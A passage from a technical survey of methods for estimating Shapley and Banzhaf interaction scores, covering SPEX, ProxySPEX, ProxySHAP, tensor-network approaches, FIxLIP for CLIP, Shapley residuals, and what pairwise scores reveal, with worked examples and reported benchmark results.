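SPEX chooses its coalitions so that the sampled values reveal which groups have large coefficients. In the running example, the coalitions ∅, {1,3}, {2,4} and {1,2,3,4} have values 0, −6, −12 and 78. Adding the first and last values, subtracting the middle two and dividing the result by four gives 24. This is the sum of the Fourier coefficients of {1,2}, {1,4}, {2,3} and {3,4}, which are 12.75, 3.75, 3.75 and 3.75.

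To find the group that dominates the sum, SPEX repeats the calculation with some players switched between present and absent. Switching player 1 in all four coalitions reverses the sign of every term that involves player 1, and the sum becomes −9. The change of sign suggests that player 1 belongs to the dominant group. Switching player 2 also gives −9, while switching player 3 or 4 gives +9, so the dominant group is {1,2}. After correcting the signs, the average of the five sums is 12, close to the true coefficient of 12.75.

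Switching players one at a time would take n repetitions. SPEX instead switches sets of players chosen from a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code, which reduces the number of repetitions to about t log₂ n. The basic decoder is guaranteed to find the dominant group if the group's size plus the number of misread signs is at most t, which Kang and colleagues set to 5. After finding a term, SPEX subtracts it from the other sums, which may reveal further terms.

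With their settings, the method uses about 768 × 5 × log₂ n evaluations, or roughly 38,000 for 1,000 players, far fewer than a full pairwise regression needs. This number grows slowly with n only if the number of large coefficients stays the same. If there are many more large coefficients than the 768 sums, few sums have a single dominant term and the decoding fails.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on movie reviews and two question-answering tasks, with words or sentences as players. They measured R², the share of v's variance that the fitted model explains on randomly masked inputs. On inputs too long for earlier interaction methods, SPEX improved on single-feature methods by up to about 20%. On short reviews, high-order Faith-Banzhaf regressions were about as accurate as SPEX, but their running time rose steeply with input length.

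### ProxySPEX, which fits trees first

Tens of thousands of evaluations are too many for a large language model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by assuming that large coefficients are hierarchical as well as few, meaning that when a group has a large coefficient, its subgroups usually do too. Boosted trees suit such games because they build up interactions one player at a time.

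ProxySPEX has three main steps:

1. Draw coalitions uniformly at random and evaluate v on them.
2. Fit boosted trees that predict v from which players are present.
3. Compute the trees' Fourier coefficients and keep the largest.

Step 3 works upward from the leaves. At a split on player i, the coefficient of a group without i is the average of its coefficients in the two branches. The coefficient of the same group plus i is half the difference between those two coefficients, taken as the branch where i is absent minus the branch where i is present. An optional fourth step refits the selected terms to the sample.

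Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on reviews and paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, articles of 64 to 128 sentences, and image-caption pairs with 60 to 85 patches and words. They used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n evaluations, which is 4,096 to 16,384 for 256 words. ProxySPEX explained roughly 15% to 25% more of v than a LASSO regression on single features. It matched SPEX with about a tenth of the evaluations, but it was only three times faster overall for a small language model and five times faster for CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption.

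The largest application treats the 50,000 training images of the CIFAR-10 dataset as players and reuses 300,000 models already trained on random halves of the data. Its results are example images, which show that the method runs at this size but are weak evidence of its accuracy. A test with 96 attention heads of a Llama language model as players is more informative. ProxySPEX was used with 5,000 evaluations to select which heads to keep, and the pruned model answered more held-out history questions correctly than one pruned with the LASSO.

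### How sparse real games are

The direct evidence for sparsity is that small models predict v well. On movie reviews and image-caption pairs, Butler and colleagues needed only about 200 of the trees' Fourier terms to keep the same accuracy. They also ran SPEX on 20 examples until R² exceeded 0.9, then checked the largest coefficients for hierarchy. When a group had one of the largest coefficients, on average more than 80% of the subgroups formed by removing one player did too.

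Some of this hierarchy follows from the choice of Fourier terms. If a group has an effect only when all its members are present, that effect is spread over the Fourier terms of all its subgroups, as happens with the four-player term in the running example. The coefficients came from SPEX, which assumes sparsity, although the high R² suggests that the assumption held for these inputs.

A more serious limitation is that R² on uniformly drawn coalitions barely measures fit on very small or very large ones. With 256 players, nearly every drawn coalition contains between 96 and 160 of them. Shapley values and SII also depend on coalitions far outside this range, where a model fitted to this sample must extrapolate. High R² is therefore better evidence that Banzhaf scores are accurate than that Shapley scores are.

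Sparsity also varies between models. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli and colleagues estimated how much of v comes from groups of different sizes. Groups of five or more contributed little in tree models but still mattered in neural networks. In the paper's benchmark of 11 Shapley estimators, FourierSHAP, which fits a sparse Fourier model, had the worst average rank. A few Fourier terms may therefore describe v well enough for some purposes without giving accurate Shapley values.

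ProxySPEX can fail even when a game is very sparse. Butler and colleagues built games with only ten nonzero Fourier coefficients, each for a random group of five players, and the trees fitted them poorly. In such a game, knowing whether one player is present does not change the average of v, so no first split looks useful. SPEX does not need large coefficients for the subgroups, so it suits these games better.

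### Why ProxySPEX is not consistent

Like any uncorrected tree model, ProxySPEX can give wrong scores even after evaluating every coalition. Discarding small Fourier terms adds a second error.

If the optional refit were unpenalized and used all coalitions, it would give every retained term its exact coefficient, and therefore its exact Banzhaf interaction score, because Fourier terms are uncorrelated over all coalitions. But SII scores also depend on the terms of larger groups, which the refit does not restore if they were dropped. The version of ProxySPEX in the shapiq library keeps enough terms to cover 95% of the sum of squared coefficients. In the running example, it drops one of the 13 smallest terms, which are all the same size. If the four-player term is dropped, the SII score of {1,2} falls from 56 to 51.

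OddSHAP avoids this problem by using ProxySPEX only to choose the terms for its own regression. ProxySHAP, by Thies and colleagues, keeps all the fitted trees and corrects their errors.

### ProxySHAP, which scores trees leaf by leaf

ProxySHAP extends Regression MSR from single players to interactions. It fits boosted trees f to the sampled coalitions, uses a new method to compute the interaction scores of f exactly, and can then add an MSR estimate of the scores of the residual game v − f.

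Each leaf of a tree adds a number c to the prediction if certain players are present and certain others are absent. To score a group T, count the following players on the path to the leaf:

- a, the players outside T that must be present
- b, the players outside T that must be absent
- u, the players inside T that must be absent

If some member of T is not on the path, the leaf contributes nothing to the score of T. Otherwise, the discrete derivative of T is $(-1)^u c$ when the a players are present and the b players are absent, and zero in every other case. The leaf's contribution is therefore $(-1)^u c$ times the probability of that event. If every other player is present with probability x, this probability is $x^a(1-x)^b$. Setting x to 1/2 gives the Banzhaf contribution, and averaging over x from 0 to 1 gives the one for SII:

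$$\text{BII: }\ (-1)^u\frac{c}{2^{a+b}},\qquad\qquad \text{SII: }\ (-1)^u\,c\,\frac{a!\,b!}{(a+b+1)!}.$$

A tree with six leaves reproduces the running example exactly. One leaf has value 18 and requires players 1 and 2 to be present and player 3 absent. For the pair {1,2}, a = 0, b = 1 and u = 0, so the leaf contributes 18/2 = 9 to the SII score. For {1,3}, a = 1, b = 0 and u = 1, so it contributes −9. It contributes nothing to pairs that include player 4, because player 4 is not on its path. Here are the contributions of all six leaves to the score of {1,2}.

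| Players present | Players absent | Leaf value | SII contribution | Banzhaf contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | −12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 18 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | | 78 | 26 | 19.5 |
| Sum | | | 56 | 51 |

Thies and colleagues derive similar formulas for other indices, including Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf.

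### Why deep trees are not a problem

A leaf whose path involves d players has a Fourier term for each of the $2^d$ subsets of those players. A tree of depth d can have $2^d$ leaves, so the worst-case bound is $4^d$ terms. ProxySPEX has to extract these terms and convert them into the desired scores. The leaf formula does not use the Fourier terms and needs only a few counts for each leaf and group. With 20 players on a path, a leaf has more than a million Fourier terms but contributes to only 210 scores for single players and pairs.

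Computing one score takes time proportional to the number of nodes in the trees. A full tree of depth d has exponentially many nodes in d, but a tree fitted to m coalitions can have at most m leaves with data in them, however deep it is. In tests on nine datasets, Thies and colleagues found that the leaf formula was from twice to more than 10,000 times as fast as Fourier extraction, except for triples in trees of depth three, where Fourier extraction was sometimes slightly faster.

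Trees also limit the number of nonzero scores, since a pair of features that never appears on the same path scores exactly zero. With 100 trees of depth six, at most 96,000 of the about 1.6 million pairs among 1,776 features can have nonzero scores.

### When to correct the trees

The MSR correction makes ProxySHAP consistent, because it removes the trees' remaining error once the sample contains every coalition. At realistic budgets it also adds MSR's noise, whose variance can grow as $n^{k-1}$ for SII, so the corrected estimates can be less accurate than the uncorrected ones. The correction also gives nearly every group a nonzero score, which makes the computation much slower.

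Thies and colleagues compared corrected and uncorrected scores on 32 tabular datasets. For pairwise SII, the correction still helped with 90 features if the budget was large enough. For triples, it made the scores worse in games with more than 30 features, even at large budgets. For pairwise Banzhaf scores, it stopped helping at about 35 features with a budget of 35,000.

Their rule of thumb is to apply the correction when n is below 30 or when the budget is far larger than $n^{k-1}$. For pairs among 100 players, $n^{k-1}$ is only 100, but in medium-sized games the correction needed more than 10,000 evaluations to help. The rule also doesn't account for how well the trees fit. A good fit makes the correction less noisy but leaves less error to correct.

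ProxySHAP uses the same coalitions to fit the trees and to correct them, despite the bias this causes. Thies and colleagues found that splitting the sample between the two steps increased the error, presumably because each then had less data. In a smaller test on five games, replacing MSR with SVARM-IQ or KernelSHAP-IQ in the correction made no consistent difference.

### Results on 54 datasets

Thies and colleagues compared ProxySHAP with KernelSHAP-IQ, ProxySPEX and three sampling methods on 54 datasets, usually explaining 30 predictions per dataset. They also tested a linear version of ProxySHAP, which replaces the trees with a regression with a column for every group up to the chosen order.

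The tree version was the most accurate method overall, often by orders of magnitude. Its advantage was most consistent for triples, where a full regression has the most columns. The main exceptions were:

| Scores | Where another method did better |
|---|---|
| SII, pairs | KernelSHAP-IQ at large budgets on three datasets with 33 to 36 features |
| SII, triples | Linear version in a few cases, such as breast cancer with 30 features |
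| Banzhaf, pairs | Linear version on some datasets, such as crime with 101 features and soybean with 35 |

These exceptions are consistent with the earlier estimates of required computation. A pairwise regression for 35 features has 630 columns, so several thousand evaluations are enough to fit it well. If v has little structure beyond pairs, trees have no advantage and may approximate smooth effects less efficiently. The linear version is therefore worth trying when there are a few dozen features and many evaluations are available.

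The comparison between ProxySHAP and ProxySPEX mostly measures the effect of discarding terms. Both methods used XGBoost trees with default settings, whereas the library's version of ProxySPEX tunes its trees. As Thies and colleagues raised the cutoff above 95%, ProxySPEX's scores moved closer to ProxySHAP's. On an insurance dataset with 85 features, even a cutoff of 99.9% discarded more than 48% of the terms, and the scores barely improved.

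### Thousands of features, and images with captions

Three of the datasets have more than 1,000 features, the largest with 1,776. For these, Thies and colleagues replaced the default 100 trees of depth six with 2,000 trees of depth three and a lower learning rate, and got much lower errors. These settings also helped on smaller datasets at low budgets, but the default caught up as the budget grew.

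A tree of depth three cannot contain an interaction among more than three players. The better settings therefore produce an order-3 polynomial, and the trees determine which terms are included. With 1,776 features, the full order-3 polynomial would have about 930 million terms.

Thies and colleagues estimated pairwise Faith-Banzhaf scores for two versions of CLIP, an image-text model, using 200 image-caption pairs. They started from FIxLIP, an existing method that fits the scores by linear regression. For the same computing time, ProxySHAP gave better explanations than both FIxLIP and ProxySPEX, as measured by how quickly the match score changed when they added or removed the highest-ranked patches and words. The correction did not help here and made the computation about ten times slower.

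The gain over regression was clearest at low budgets. With 72 players, the regression has 2,628 coefficients besides the constant, so 1,000 evaluations cannot determine them. CLIP encodes images and captions separately, so a user can combine every masked image with every masked caption and get about 26,000 values of v from 1,000 calls to one version of the model. With these extra values, ProxySHAP's advantage was mostly limited to small numbers of calls.

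### Do the tests favor trees?

Tree surrogates may do well simply because many of the explained models are trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this concern but note that ProxySHAP also did well on neural networks. The explained model is a neural network for 30 of the 54 datasets, including 22 with TabPFN, a network for tabular data, so trees can also approximate games that do not come from trees.

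The evidence is weaker for large games. In all but one of the datasets with more than 25 players, the model being explained is a tree model, and the exception is a graph neural network with 35 players. Two synthetic games have 70 and 90 players, but they are sums of terms that each require a whole group of players to be present, and a single tree leaf can represent such a term exactly. The tests on CLIP, a neural network, had up to 72 players, but without exact scores they could only measure how useful the explanations were.

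The ProxySPEX experiments partly fill this gap, since trees predicted language models' outputs on inputs of hundreds of words better than additive models did. But predicting v well does not guarantee accurate scores for individual pairs. The claim that ProxySHAP is the most accurate method is therefore well supported for tree models of any size and for neural networks with up to about 25 features. For neural networks with more features, it is plausible but mostly untested.

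### Tensor networks for graph-structured inputs

Tensor networks are another compact model with scores that are easy to compute. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) uses them to explain predictions about graphs, such as molecules, with the nodes as players. It approximates the table of all $2^n$ values of v by a tensor network, which has one small array for each node and links the arrays along the edges of the graph. The size of each link, called the bond dimension, limits how strongly the parts of the graph it connects can interact. The values of v can be arranged in a matrix with a row for each coalition from one part of the graph and a column for each coalition from the other. If a single link of size χ connects the two parts, the network can represent v exactly only if this matrix has rank at most χ. In the running example, the matrix for the split between {1,2} and {3,4} has rank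 2.

This assumption differs from sparsity. For example, if v(∅) = 1 and each player who joins doubles v, all $2^n$ Möbius coefficients equal 1, but every such matrix has rank 1. After fitting the network, TN-SHAP-G computes its Shapley values and SII scores by evaluating it at about n presence probabilities and integrating the resulting polynomials, with no further calls to the original model. On molecular benchmarks, the cosine similarity with exact Shapley values exceeded 0.99 with as few as 50 evaluations. This is a fairly lenient test because cosine similarity ignores errors in the overall scale of the scores. Heidari and Rabusseau note that dense interactions between distant nodes may require larger links or a different network layout. As with ProxySPEX, there is no correction step, so any error in the fitted model carries over into the scores.

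## What interaction scores show that Shapley values hide

Estimating a score for every pair takes many more evaluations of v than estimating one score per player. The extra evaluations can be worthwhile because a Shapley value averages a player's marginal contributions, and large contributions of opposite sign can cancel.

### A feature that matters but scores zero

The simplest example is an exclusive-or of two players, where v is 1 if exactly one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Player 1 raises v by 1 when it joins the empty coalition and lowers v by 1 when it joins player 2. These changes average to 0, and the same holds for player 2, so both Shapley values are 0. The pair's interaction score is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. 2-SII gives each player a score of 1 and the pair a score of −2, for a total of 0.

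*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical admissions model that produces this game. Its output is g + d − 2gd, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 depending on the department. The model admits applicants whose output is positive. A woman who applies to department 1 gets 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies there gets 2 and is admitted. If g and d are independent and each averages zero, the woman's Shapley values for gender and department are both 0. An auditor who looked only at the Shapley value for gender would miss the discrimination.

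In the running example, players 1 and 2 have the highest Shapley values, 27 and 21, although each lowers v when alone. The ranking is reasonable because together they add a lot. But adding player 1 to any coalition that lacks player 2 lowers v by 6, so 27 is not the effect of adding player 1 to every coalition. The pair's SII score of 56 indicates that the two depend on each other.

### Different games with the same Shapley values

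A player's Shapley value includes an equal share of every Möbius coefficient that involves the player. This reduces up to $2^n-1$ coefficients to n numbers, so many games have the same Shapley values. An additive game that assigns 27, 21, 15 and 15 to the four players has the same Shapley values as the running example, but in the additive game player 1 adds 27 to the value of every coalition it joins. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that the same problem occurs at every order below n, so two different models can also have identical scores for all players and pairs.

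Kumar and colleagues compare the models $x_1+x_2+x_3$ and $x_1+2x_2x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1), with independent features that average zero. All three Shapley values are 1 in both models, but raising $x_2$ from 1 to 2 increases the first model's output by 1 and the second's by 2. The interaction score of the pair {2,3} is 0 in the first model and 2 in the second.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) measures how often features with similar Shapley values interact differently with the other features. The method compares a feature's effect on its own with its effect when all other features have their actual values, then labels the feature by whether the others amplify its effect, replace it, switch it off, reverse it or leave it unchanged. In random forests trained on four tabular datasets, between 45% and 57% of feature pairs with nearly equal Shapley values (the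 same sign and a difference of at most 10%) had different labels. These figures cover only features with a relevant effect and a reliable label, about a quarter of the total.

### A film review and a house

Fumagalli and colleagues used 2-SII to explain why a DistilBERT model rated an excerpt from a film review as positive. The word "forget" has a negative score of its own, but the pair "never" and "forget" has a large positive score and accounts for much of the prediction. A single score for "forget" would mix the two effects.

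In the other example, a model trained on California data prices a house in San Francisco at $454,000. Latitude and longitude both have positive Shapley values. Once the explanation includes pairs of features, latitude's own score drops to almost zero, and most of its contribution moves to its pair with longitude.

These examples are single predictions chosen as illustrations, so they show what pair scores can reveal but not how often those scores change an explanation. The housing result also depends on the choice of index, because 2-SII can give misleading single-feature scores when larger groups of features interact.

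### Matching words to image patches

Interactions matter most when a model's task is to compare its inputs. CLIP and similar models turn an image and a caption into two vectors and output their cosine similarity. The players are image patches and caption tokens (words or parts of words). A word such as "dog" should raise the similarity mainly when the patches showing the dog are visible. A single score for the word averages over versions of the image with and without those patches.

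*Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik et al., 2025) introduced FIxLIP for these models. It scores every token and every pair of tokens with the weighted form of the Faith-Banzhaf regression, in which each token is present independently with probability p. A larger p makes it less likely that most of the image is hidden, in which case the model's output may mean little. To get one score per token, such as for a heatmap, we can add p times the sum of the token's pair scores to its individual score, which gives its weighted Banzhaf value.

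The choice of p determines where the explanation is accurate. In tests that deleted tokens step by step, p = 0.7 did better while less than half of the input was missing, and p = 0.3 did better once more was missing.

Banzhaf weights also make sampling faster. Because each token is kept or masked independently, FIxLIP can combine every masked image with every masked caption, so a thousand of each give a million values of v. These values are not independent of each other, and by Baniecki and colleagues' bound, they estimate the fitting error as precisely as somewhere between 500 and a million independent draws would. The method cut the time spent running the model by a factor of more than 20 and the total time by a factor of about five. It is not known whether the Shapley weights can be split between image and caption in this way.

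To test the scores, Baniecki and colleagues combined four ImageNet pictures into one image and wrote captions that named one to four of the objects. The score between a word and a patch should be positive if the patch shows the word's object and negative otherwise. The table gives the share of the total absolute score that has the correct sign, averaged over 500 inputs. Random scores would get 0.25. Grad-ECLIP produces heatmaps from the model's gradients, and XCLIP scores only pairs of one word and one patch.

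| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Banzhaf values | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley weights | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The single-token methods get worse with each added object, while the pairwise methods do not. This is partly due to the test's design, since a method that gives each patch one score can't show which word the patch matches. XCLIP did best with several objects but poorly in the deletion tests, probably because it leaves out single-token effects and pairs within the image or the caption. With a sixteenth as many values of v, the Shapley-weighted version of FIxLIP did at least as well as the Banzhaf versions. This test therefore shows no gain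 in accuracy from Banzhaf weights, and their advantages here are speed and the ability to choose p.

Pair scores can also show that a model matched a caption to an image for the wrong reason. In one example, the strongest interaction was between the caption token "doll" and an image patch containing the printed word "dollar".

FIxLIP is harder to use on specialized text. In *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*, Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026) applied it to medical images. BiomedCLIP splits "saddle embolus" into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us", and the resulting scores were noisy, so they used a grammar parser to merge related tokens into one player. On short captions, this raised the deletion-test score from 0.73 to 0.79, a small gain compared with the standard deviations of 0.34 and 0.41.

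On captions longer than 30 words, the ungrouped tokens did slightly better in the deletion test. Rymarski and colleagues suggest that ungrouped tokens track the model's scattered attention to background words, which grouping removes. But if the model responds to those words, a faithful explanation should include them. Grouping improved adjusted R² on long captions, but this measure penalizes the number of terms, so it favors explanations with fewer players.

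### Shapley residuals

Kumar and colleagues propose a warning to attach to a Shapley value instead of a score for each pair. Their Shapley residual measures how much information is lost when one number replaces all of a player's marginal contributions. For player i, it starts from the game $v_i$ that solves

$$\min_{v_i:\ v_i(\varnothing)=0}\ \sum_{S}\sum_{j\notin S}\Big(v_i(S\cup\{j\})-v_i(S)-\mathbf 1[j=i]\,\Delta_i(S)\Big)^2 .$$

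Ideally, player i would contribute to the game $v_i$ what it contributes to v, and every other player would contribute nothing. Usually no game satisfies this exactly, so $v_i$ is the best fit, and the remaining errors form the residual. The value of the full coalition in this game, $v_i(N)$, is player i's Shapley value. The residual is zero exactly when player i's marginal contribution to v is the same in every coalition.

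For player 1 of the exclusive-or, the best $v_1$ gives 1/2 to each player alone and 0 to both together. The four errors are all 1/2 in size, so their squares add up to 1. Player 1's marginal contributions are 1 and −1, and their squares add up to 2, so by this measure half of the information is lost.

Residuals can also be computed for groups. The residuals of players 1 and 2 sum to zero here, so the two interact only with each other. In the model $x_1+2x_2x_3$, the residual is zero for player 1 and for the pair {2,3}, but not for player 2 or player 3 alone.

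A case with real data shows why the warning is useful. Kumar and colleagues trained a small decision tree to predict from the light level and the hour whether an office is occupied. For a light level of 320 at hour 10, the game is:

| Features present | Predicted probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.24 |
| Hour | 0.25 |
| Light | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.01 |

Light raises the probability by 0.16 when the hour is unknown and lowers it by 0.24 when the hour is known. Its Shapley value is the average of these two effects, −0.04, so light looks almost irrelevant. The interaction score for light and hour is 0.01 − 0.25 − 0.40 + 0.24 = −0.40, ten times as large in magnitude. The residual for light is also large at such points.

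A player's residual covers interactions of every size, but it does not show which other players are involved. Kumar and colleagues also compute residuals from all $2^n$ values of v, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 features.

### When the scores recover a model's own terms

A generalized additive model of order k is a sum of functions that each depend on at most k features, such as one function of age plus another of age and income. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that k-SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of order k all return the values of such a model's terms at the explained input. For k = 1, ordinary Shapley values recover an additive model exactly, even if its terms are nonlinear.

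The result requires either that the absent features take random values that do not depend on the present features, or that the features themselves are independent. In a test on a model with no interactions, the standard KernelSHAP software returned values that lay almost exactly on the model's own curve for one feature.

"The model's terms" needs some care, because the same function can be split into terms in several ways. For the product $x_1x_2$ of independent features with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the scores are

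$$m(\{1\})=(x_1-\mu_1)\mu_2,\qquad m(\{1,2\})=(x_1-\mu_1)(x_2-\mu_2).$$

At the input (3, 1), the pair's score is −1 if both means are 2, but 3 if both are 0. The split therefore depends on the background data, which can change even the sign of a pair's score.

The theorem also suggests a way to detect interactions without computing pair scores. In an additive model, two people of the same age get the same Shapley value for age. If a plot of Shapley values against age shows a cloud instead of a curve, the model must combine age with other features. Bordt and von Luxburg found such a cloud for a nearest-neighbor model that predicts income. The cloud narrowed to a curve as they raised the order of the explanation to 10, the number of features.

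Few complex models have a low order, and high-order terms are hard to measure even when the explanation includes every coalition. When v is an average over random stand-in values, errors in that average create false interactions. On a synthetic checkerboard function, Bordt and von Luxburg measured a three-way term precisely. They could also detect a seven-way term, but measuring it precisely would have taken an impractical number of samples.

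### What a pair score depends on

An interaction score depends on the choice of index, which in the 11-player team decides whether two people seem to help or hinder each other. It depends just as much on how we simulate absent features. Take the additive model $x_1+3x_2$ at the input (1, 1), with two standard normal features whose correlation is α. If we draw absent features independently of the present ones, the pair's score is 0. If we predict them from the present ones, then v({1}) = 1 + 3α, v({2}) = 3 + α and v(N) = 4, so the pair's score is −4α. With a correlation of 0.5, the score is −2, which reflects redundancy in the data, since the model has no interaction.

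A pair's score also does not identify the kind of interaction. Oh compares two cases that get the same score, with features that are each high half of the time. In the first, the rule outputs 1 if either feature is high. Both are high, so each makes the other unnecessary. In the second, the rule outputs 1 only if both features are high. Feature 2 is low, so feature 1 has no effect on the output.

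| Rule and input | Feature 1, Shapley value | Feature 2, Shapley value | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either high; both are | 0.125 | 0.125 | −0.25 |
| Both high; feature 2 is low | 0.125 | −0.375 | −0.25 |

Feature 1 has the same Shapley value and the same pair score in both cases, and only feature 2's score differs. When Oh tried to identify the kind of interaction from feature 1's score and the pair score, the method never separated the two cases on fitted models, and its overall accuracy was about 50%. Adding the sign of the partner's score raised accuracy to 91–94%. Pair scores are therefore much more informative when read with both features' scores.

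Even a correct interaction score describes the model, which may differ from the process that produced the data. When Oh trained models on noisy data from an additive function, where every true interaction is zero, the largest pair score under k-SII was about 4% of the output's standard deviation for tree models and 1% for a neural network. These interactions are real features of the fitted models, so estimating the scores more accurately would not remove them.

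The same caution applies to larger effects. In a model of medical insurance charges, Oh found that smoking's interaction component changes sign at a body-mass index of 30. The sign change describes the model's predictions, but it does not establish how a person's charges would change if they stopped smoking.

### Whether people can use the scores

An explanation that scores every pair of inputs quickly becomes too long to read. A CLIP model with 196 image patches and 30 text tokens has 25,425 pairs. To shorten the explanation, Baniecki and colleagues keep only the 72 tokens with the largest individual scores, or only the pairs of one word and one patch. The first method could miss tokens that matter only in combination, like those in the exclusive-or, because their individual scores are zero.

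Bordt and von Luxburg instead draw one bar per feature and divide each group's score equally among its members. The parts of a bar add up to the feature's Shapley value. In the exclusive-or, each feature's bar has two parts, +1 for its own effect and −1 for its half of the pair score, so the reader can see that the Shapley value of zero comes from cancellation. The plot stays readable with many features, but it does not show which features interact.

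There is little evidence on whether interaction scores help people. Baniecki and colleagues cite user studies by Liang and colleagues as showing that people need pairwise visualizations to understand complex models of images and text, but they leave the usability of FIxLIP to future work. Kumar and colleagues warn that practitioners may misread residuals.

*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) reports less encouraging results from a small study of a related tool, which plots predictions against one feature while the user fixes other features one at a time. The tool does not use a Shapley index, but one of its views separates a feature's main effect from its interaction effect. All five participants, machine-learning experts, struggled with that view, and only three eventually felt they understood it. They had much less trouble with the plots of predictions for subsets of the data, and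 they rated the tool's usability at 82 out of 100. Five people are too few for a firm conclusion, but for an important pair of features, showing the four predictions behind the score, as in the office example, may be clearer than showing the score alone.
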